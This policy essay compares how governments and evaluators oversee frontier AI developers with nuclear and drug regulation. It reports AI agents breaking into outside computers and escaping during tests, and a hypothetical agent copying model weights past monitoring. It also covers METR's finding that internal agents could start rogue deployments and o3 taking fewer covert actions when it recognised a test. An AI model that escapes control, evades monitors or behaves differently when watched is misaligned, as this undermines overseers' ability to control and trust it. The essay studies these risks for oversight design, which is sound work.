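The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that they went to more than thirty companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten developers of the most advanced models received questions on safety and about twenty companies received questions on copyright. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms. The Commission also sent guidance on how outsiders should evaluate a model.

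OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into other organisations' computers. The AI Office judged those documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A private evaluator that reached the same judgement could only have asked the companies for more.

It isn't entirely clear whether a company could have declined to answer. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that for some other AI systems under the Act, a company may ignore a "simple" request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. Article 91 doesn't distinguish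 "simple" requests from others, so a developer of a general-purpose model would be unwise to treat the title as permission not to reply.

Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The agents escaped during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped to negotiate the Act, say this leaves Europeans unprotected. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, replied that the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

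The exemption's wording supports the lawmakers' position if a company is testing a model it has never sold in Europe. The Commission's position is stronger when the model is already on sale, or when the incident raises doubts about how the company manages the risks of its other models. Drug law avoids this problem because the FDA's control begins before the first human trial.

The AI Office may also struggle to use the powers it has. It employs around 125 people, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and Benifei thinks that is far too few. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export controls, and an official admitted that this could happen again. The Commission is building its own secure facilities for testing models, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports, but these won't help if another government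 blocks access to a model.

### The European code's terms for evaluators

A company can show that it meets the EU AI Act's safety duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies.

The code's signatories promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model that poses systemic risk before they release it. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. Evaluators should have enough access and time. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks, twice what METR had with Claude Opus 5.5.

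After release, signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to the model for research, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't normally delay publication of those evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. This deadline makes the rules stricter than the American agreements in one respect, but companies still choose which evaluators get access.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before enforcement began, predicted that the office's first months would determine whether companies took the code seriously or treated it as a voluntary gesture.

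### Reports and audits in the American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws that deal directly with developers' internal use of their own models. It applies mainly to developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

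Under SB 53, California receives information about models that the public has never seen and that the EU may have no power to ask about. But it gets only the developer's own summary, and the law gives it no right to go in and test a model. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies of this size.

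SB 53 requires developers to publish safety documents, from which they may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security. A developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and must keep the full text for five years. Anthropic's agreement with METR for the November report contained no comparable duty to justify each cut.

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, goes beyond reporting by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. A strict reading of the independence requirement would exclude Accenture, which profits when businesses adopt Claude. The law doesn't specify who designates auditors. If developers choose their own, they will be able to find a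 lenient one, as the factories in Gujarat could.

California took the opposite approach, approving evaluators without requiring developers to use them. Under SB 813, enacted in September 2026, a state agency will designate *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private evaluators that have shown expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers can still hire evaluators that are not designated. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

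Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five approved independent verification organisations (IVOs). A company that passes an IVO's assessment can use the result to support its defence in a civil case. This could encourage companies that worry about lawsuits to take part, but it could also lead them to look for the most lenient IVO, as banks did with credit rating agencies.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a conservative think tank's report on the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against laws that prescribe how to build a model, but a weaker one against giving inspectors a right of access, which would be just as useful after the technology had changed.

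### Voluntary testing in Washington

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to set up a scheme for testing advanced models before release. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance clearance, so developers can decline testing, or can release a model whatever the testers find.

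The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. The companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can sue a company for breaking the accord, though its directors might be embarrassed if they had to explain why it had no auditor.

Lying to the testers would be riskier for an AI company than refusing to see them, because the law on false statements that Ranbaxy broke also applies to AI companies.

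### Three proposals for a federal law

Three of the competing proposals in Congress show the main choices:

| | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | Private evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| When | Every six months | Before release and after substantial changes, for 30 days plus a possible 30 more | Regularly |
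| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| On what grounds | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | A danger that is near and foreseeable, and could kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cost over $1 billion |

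The FRONTIER Act contains the broadest power to stop a developer. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In September, OpenAI backed the bill's requirement for independent audits, which CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes as the company's first support for a federal requirement for outside assessment.

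Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Gottheimer says that private testers are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The bill would require developers to give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release. The FDA works to a similar 30-day limit when a company wants to begin human trials, but it examines the drug again, for much longer, before the company can sell it, whereas the NSA would normally have only one chance to examine a model.

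Anthropic's proposal, which it shared privately with members of Congress, sets the strictest conditions for stopping a model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of this kind would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. All other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend a model, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) by the law firm Baker Botts. The firm points out that no incident the leading developers have disclosed caused harm on that scale.

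The power could still apply, since the test is about future harm. But the government would have to persuade a judge that a model might hurt more than 50 people, and nobody has an equivalent of the NRC's risk calculations to support such a forecast. The NRC didn't need one to close Peach Bottom. Requiring a judge's approval does have the advantage of making it harder for a president to shut down a company he disliked.

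Kalkar and colleagues object that proposals like these focus on catastrophes and neglect more common harms, such as those from AI in hiring. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, which might include the Illinois law on audits.

### The bills after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Bills that haven't become law when the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

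Lori Trahan, the Democrat who helped to write the FRONTIER Act, was already revising it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the bill, and would add audits of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

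A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to oversee it.

Trump has opposed regulating the industry and could veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, so the FRONTIER Act's chances depend heavily on keeping Republican support.

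### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute relies on developers' agreement to test their models. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results. No law required the companies to allow this, and the institute can't make a developer provide a model, allow more time for testing or delay a release.

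Developers have reasons to cooperate with the institute. It has skilled staff and can draw on the intelligence services' knowledge of cyberattacks and weapons, which a company could not easily buy. Refusing might also strengthen the case for compulsory testing. But these reasons are weakest when a developer expects a test to find problems, which is when the public most needs the test. The British government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but by September 2026 it had no such bill before Parliament.

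### After a warning, when no law applies

Suppose an evaluator working inside an American AI company finds that the company's monitoring system would miss an agent copying a model's weights to an outside server. She tells the engineers who run the system, and they may well fix it that day. If they don't, she has to persuade someone more senior.

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of its safety policy, and OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that advises its leaders. These insiders understand the technical problem and can act quickly, but they work for the executives whose product a serious warning might delay.

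The evaluator's warning could next go to the board, which at OpenAI would mean its Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can already approach this committee. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee would have the power to require safety measures, including halting a release. OpenAI agreed to this as part of the restructuring, so the attorney general has some basis for objecting if the company removes that power.

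Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, can elect a majority of its directors. The trust could replace directors who ignored a warning, but this is a slow way to stop one model. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

If the board does nothing, the evaluator can publish her finding, within the limits of her agreement with the company. She may have to leave out details that would help somebody exploit the weakness, which are often the ones that would convince other experts. Customers might then demand a repair and politicians might ask questions, but her finding alone would not give any of them the power to compel the company to act.

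An outside evaluator could also take a warning to a government. SB 53 requires California's emergency office to accept reports of serious safety incidents from the public, and the EU's AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, as Mätzler notes. But a weakness that has not yet caused harm may not count as an incident, and an evaluator bound by a confidentiality clause may hesitate to report it. SB 53 protects certain employees of the developer from retaliation, but not outside evaluators. A compulsory report like the one in Anthropic's draft would help, because a private contract can't normally forbid what the law requires.

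### Powers present, proposed and absent

The table compares existing and proposed powers over AI developers with those of American nuclear and drug regulators. Britain has no column because its institute has none of these powers.

| Power | Nuclear plants (NRC) | Medicines (FDA) | AI: European Union | AI: US states | AI: US federal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before use or sale | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Proposed: NSA review |
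| Demand records | Present | Present | Present | Partial: summaries and incident reports in California | Proposed |
| Enter premises | Present | Present | Absent from the articles on general-purpose models | Absent | Absent |
| Test the product | Present | Present | Present, including weights | Partial: private audits in Illinois from 2028 | Voluntary; compulsory tests proposed |
| Choose the examiner | Present | Present | Present | Partial: California approves evaluators, but developers needn't use them | Proposed: licensing or registration |
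| Stop use or sale | Present | Present | Present, if the company breaks the Act or a serious risk emerges | Absent | Proposed: order by the commerce secretary or a judge |
| Punish refusal | Present | Present | Present: up to 3 per cent of turnover | Partial: up to $1 million per violation in California | Absent, though lying to an agency is a crime |
| Publish findings | Present, except on security | Present for approvals and many rejections | No duty to publish evaluations | Partial: developers publish safety documents, but internal-use summaries stay confidential | Proposed: public reports on new models |

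## How far the comparison with AI holds

People who want governments to inspect AI developers often compare them with drug makers. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that critics liken the present arrangements to letting pharmaceutical companies sell drugs that no regulator has cleared. The comparison rests on three premises:

1. Outside scrutiny reduces harm in the nuclear, drug and biological industries.
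2. It does so through features that AI developers could share, such as inspectors who can see the work and officials who can stop it.
3. Governments and evaluators can build those features before the worst risks arrive.

If all three are true, AI developers should face the same kind of scrutiny, provided that it prevents more harm than it causes. Some economists doubt that drug and nuclear regulation meet that condition.

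### Random inspections in California

The best evidence that inspections make people safer comes from ordinary factories and workshops. Such evidence is hard to get because inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had an accident. Injury rates at these workplaces are high, which makes inspections look useless, but they usually fall again even without a visit, which makes inspections look effective. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that the usual statistical corrections can give highly inaccurate results.

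Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 eligible firms that were not chosen, pairing firms from the same industry and region that were as close in size as possible. The economists used injury figures from workers' compensation insurance instead of firms' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep better records, which makes injuries appear to rise.

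Inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries than the others, and the cost of their injury claims was 26 per cent lower. The improvement lasted at least five years. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that 4.4 per cent of inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. He found no loss of jobs, pay or sales, though the estimate for sales was imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent.

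A second trial covered a federal programme aimed at workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. In 2023 the same three economists reported in the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* that each random inspection under this programme prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 per cent reduction.

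More inspection doesn't always help. The economists who ran the Gujarat audit trial also doubled inspections at randomly chosen factories there, and reported in *Econometrica* in 2018 that compliance rose only slightly. The regulator had already been finding the worst polluters, so the extra visits mostly turned up smaller violations, which it seldom punished.

These trials support the first premise for harms that happen often and have causes an inspector can see, such as a missing guard on a saw. They give much less support to the claim that inspectors prevent rare disasters. Levine also warned against judging voluntary schemes by their members' records. Firms in a federal voluntary safety programme had few injuries, but they needed a low injury rate to join. Similarly, if AI companies that invite evaluators have fewer incidents, this may be because careful companies are more willing to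 invite them.

### Why nobody has run such a trial on reactors or drugs

If each of America's 95 reactors had a 20-in-a-million chance of core damage a year, like the example plant with its pump working, the country would expect one damaged core about every 500 years. No government would let the NRC withdraw its inspectors from half the plants as an experiment. Even if one did, and the risk at those plants doubled, researchers would have to wait centuries to see the difference.

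No country has let a random selection of drugs onto the market without review. The nearest thing to a comparison is thalidomide, a sedative that companies sold in dozens of countries from 1957. About 10,000 babies were born with malformations. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the drug because the evidence of safety was poor, and the United States had only a handful of cases.

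In 1962 Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked. The FDA then reviewed the products it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. This is good evidence that companies sell many useless medicines when nobody requires proof that they work, but it doesn't show how many lives the new rule saved.

### Delayed medicines and dearer reactors

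Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half and had cost patients more than it saved them. His critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before the law and had also fallen in other countries.

In a 2008 paper in the *Journal of Public Economics*, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated the health effects of the faster reviews that followed the 1992 law on drug company fees. They calculated that earlier access to medicines had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. If they are right, slow review had been doing serious harm. But the FDA sped up mainly by hiring more reviewers, so much of the harm came from having too few staff, not from the requirement to submit evidence.

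American reactors became much more expensive to build from the 1970s. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues reported in *Joule* in 2020 that safety rules explained only part of the increase, though many people blame the NRC for it. Falling productivity on construction sites and the rising cost of engineering and supervision also contributed heavily. More expensive reactors can also lead to deaths if utilities burn coal instead.

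Inspection is cheap compared with design requirements and licensing delays, which are the expensive parts of nuclear regulation. At $320 an hour, the old programme of 2,018 hours a year cost a site with two reactors about $650,000. Two large reactors selling electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour would earn roughly $630 million a year. Inspection and the NRC's annual charge of about $5 million per reactor together come to less than 2 per cent of that revenue.

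AI developers could therefore accept inspectors without losing much, but waiting for permission to release a model might be expensive. If a company replaces its best model every six months, a 30-day review takes up a sixth of the model's commercial life.

### No agreed measure of AI risk

The NRC can estimate the risk from a neglected pump and give it a colour rating, but nobody can do the same for an AI agent that might escape its developer's control. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a "lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field. It adds that most standards for managing AI risk were written before general-purpose models and apply to narrower systems.

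METR's *time horizon* is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. It is the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that a model can complete at a given success rate, often 50 per cent. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in early 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could barely tell the upper limit of its abilities.

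METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. In the title of the accompanying post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". In one new task, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

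Measures of the same company can also differ widely. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR, however, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only twice as fast as before. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of real tasks that models could complete grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. If he is right, a regulator that relied on benchmarks might intervene too early, although a model that struggles with messy office work may still be good at breaking into computers.

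The disagreement matters most when a rule depends on a threshold. Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI enabled it to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company's August report put the speed-up at less than two, while METR got 1.97 from the private figures. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the public scores support only about 1.4, because one unusually large training run may have caused a single jump. Anthropic has since said in its stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold and is evaluating the implications. An NRC inspector's finding can be just as disputed, but the agency decides the rating, and its rules already set out what happens next.

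Regulators in older industries began inspecting before they could measure risk well. The United States had licensed power reactors for more than fifteen years when the first full estimate of accident probabilities, the *Reactor Safety Study*, appeared in 1975. Until then regulators relied on engineering rules, such as requiring a backup for essential safety equipment. AI also lacks a good measure of risk, which is a reason not to copy the NRC's colour scale yet. Inspection need not wait for one, though, since much of the data for the reactor estimates came from plants that regulators were already inspecting.

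### Models that change between inspections

Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, two of them at about the time METR was studying the company. An evaluator who completes a thorough report on one model may find that the company's staff have already moved on to the next. METR is also short of people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure new models late or skip some entirely.

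Nuclear and drug regulators also deal with products that change, though more slowly. An operator can alter its reactor without asking the NRC first if the change would raise the risk of an accident only minimally, if at all, but it must keep a written evaluation for inspectors to check. Since 2022, makers of medical devices have been able to get the FDA's approval for a plan that describes what they may later change and how they will test the result. Such plans suit AI software that the makers keep updating.

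A similar plan could work for small updates to an AI model, but it would work less well for a new model trained from scratch, because the developer doesn't know beforehand what the model will be able to do. Evaluators can also examine things that last longer than a model, such as agents' permissions and how staff respond to alarms. Even those can change within weeks, which strengthens the case for continuous access.

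### Harm before there is a product

A system that controls only what a company may sell would miss some of the worst AI risks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents in use inside AI companies plausibly had "the ability and motive" to start a small *rogue deployment*, in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

The break-in at Hugging Face supports the same point. Apollo Research argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught it, because it happened much earlier in development. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general alleged the incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. No court has yet tested that claim.

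This weakens the comparison with drug approval but not with other kinds of scrutiny. The FDA must have the chance to object before a company first gives a new drug to people, years before the company can sell it. A laboratory has to register before it can keep anthrax, whether or not it ever makes a product. Anyone designing rules for internal AI use could learn more from these examples than from the final decision on whether to approve a drug for sale.

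It is difficult to decide when the rules should start to apply, because an AI model gains abilities gradually during training, whereas a laboratory either has anthrax or doesn't. The rules could start to apply when computing use reaches a set amount, or when staff give a model access to company systems. Both thresholds would be easy to check, but they don't track danger very closely.

### Models that recognise a test

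Unlike a pump under inspection, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model often wrote that it might be under evaluation, and further experiments indicated that it took fewer covert actions when it identified the situation as a test. Part of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

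People also behave better under observation, which is why nuclear inspectors turn up unannounced and check records that people made when nobody was watching.

AI evaluators could rely on records even more. A company can log every command an agent issues, and often its written reasoning, while no plant records everything its operators do and think. An evaluator who reads logs of ordinary internal work doesn't need to stage a test that the model might notice. However, a model that knows the company keeps these logs might still adjust its behaviour. The experience of older industries is probably least useful for this difference, because dealing with it requires research into how models work as well as better access.

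### Competition across borders

Unlike most American utilities, AI developers compete for customers, and they do so in several countries. Some governments also see the technology as a source of national power. When Amodei called for slower development in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. A country that delays its own developers can't be sure that other countries will delay theirs.

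This objection is more serious for some kinds of scrutiny than for others. METR's study took the equivalent of two and a half people, and Anthropic kept training new models while they worked. Access on that scale is very unlikely to decide a race, but a power to halt training could, especially if a foreign rival kept going.

Regulators can also reach foreign companies that want to sell in their markets, as the FDA does with Indian factories and the EU does with American AI developers. They can't easily reach a model that a company uses only inside another country, or one that anybody can download. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators on both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members review each other's plants. But reactor operators gain nothing from a rival's accident and learn few valuable secrets by visiting its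 plants, so their cooperation is only limited evidence that AI companies could do the same.

### Two inspectors for a reactor site, six evaluators for an AI company

Stein and colleagues have made the fullest attempt to work out how many people AI inspection would need. They studied nine systems of auditing, eight in the United States and a European one for large online platforms. They picked industries that governments treat as critical and where companies file many patents. They scored each on factors such as how uncertain the risks were and how sensitive the information was, then compared the scores with how much of the auditing public bodies did.

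Many of the scores rely on rough proxies. The length of technical standards and the share still in draft are proxies for uncertainty about risk, and the number of news search results is a proxy for public concern. The nuclear case also covers only cybersecurity at power plants, not the resident inspectors' work, and the life-science case covers medical software rather than drugs.

Stein and colleagues concluded that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. They called this a "first, simplistic estimate", partly because the size of an industry may not predict how many audits it needs. The study did not measure effectiveness, so it can't show that hundreds of staff would be enough or that fewer would not.

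A simple comparison gives a sense of the present scale. It counts only people stationed on site and assumes that they work there full time:

| | People | Length of stay | Person-years in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear site with two reactors | 2 resident inspectors | Permanent | 2 |
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | Ongoing | 6 |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | 2 |

On these figures, Anthropic has three times as many people watching it as a single nuclear site, but a nuclear company can have many sites. Constellation, the largest American nuclear operator, has reactors at about a dozen, so at least two dozen resident inspectors watch it. They have written rules to check against and more than 2,000 colleagues at the NRC to call on. METR often has to invent the tests it uses, and it had about 30 staff in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

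Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. His company works in a related business, but the arithmetic supports him. Placing six people at each of five frontier developers would take 30, as many as METR employed in April. Placing two dozen at each would take 120, roughly the whole staff of the EU's AI Office. Building tests and checking results would take more people, so a total in the hundreds looks like a reasonable guess.

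Anthropic says it is in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, about adding them as evaluators. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators still need a viable way to pay for the work.

The NRC began placing resident inspectors in 1978 and took about three years to have one at every operating site. It had legal authority, an industry full of engineers to recruit, and the urgency created by a disaster. A similar effort begun in early 2027 would finish in about 2030, but OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the companies' forecasts are right, a complete inspectorate is unlikely to exist in time. More evaluators could work inside the companies much sooner, because this requires contracts and money but no new agency.

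### Four views of what to build

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told the Senate in May 2023 that AI needed a safety review like the FDA's before wide release. The drug model is attractive because the company must supply the evidence and loses money until it does. Supporters can fairly reply to worries about measurement that the FDA also exercises judgement. A harder problem for them is that a clinical trial has an end point, such as a heart attack, while loss of control has no agreed equivalent. A regulator that demanded proof of safety today might have to reject every model or accept weak evidence.

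Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, instead proposed in 2023 that governments set the goals and license private regulators, which developers would have to hire. This system could draw on the few people who already know how to test models, and its methods could change faster than legislation. But developers might choose the most lenient regulator, so the proposal depends heavily on how well the government polices the regulators.

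Supporters of government testing think some of the work is too sensitive for private firms. Testing whether a model can help design a weapon, for example, may require classified knowledge. But government testers would face the same recruitment difficulties and political pressure as other public evaluators.

Some people think compulsory scrutiny is premature, at least beyond reporting rules. Trump has praised AI companies for their "tremendous self-policing". A more careful argument, close to AEI's, is that writing today's benchmarks into law could force companies to spend years passing tests that no longer measured anything useful. Large developers could afford this more easily than small ones. The dispute over whether Anthropic's speed-up is a factor of 1.4 or 2 shows how easily a fixed threshold could give the wrong result, though this is not an argument against a right of access.
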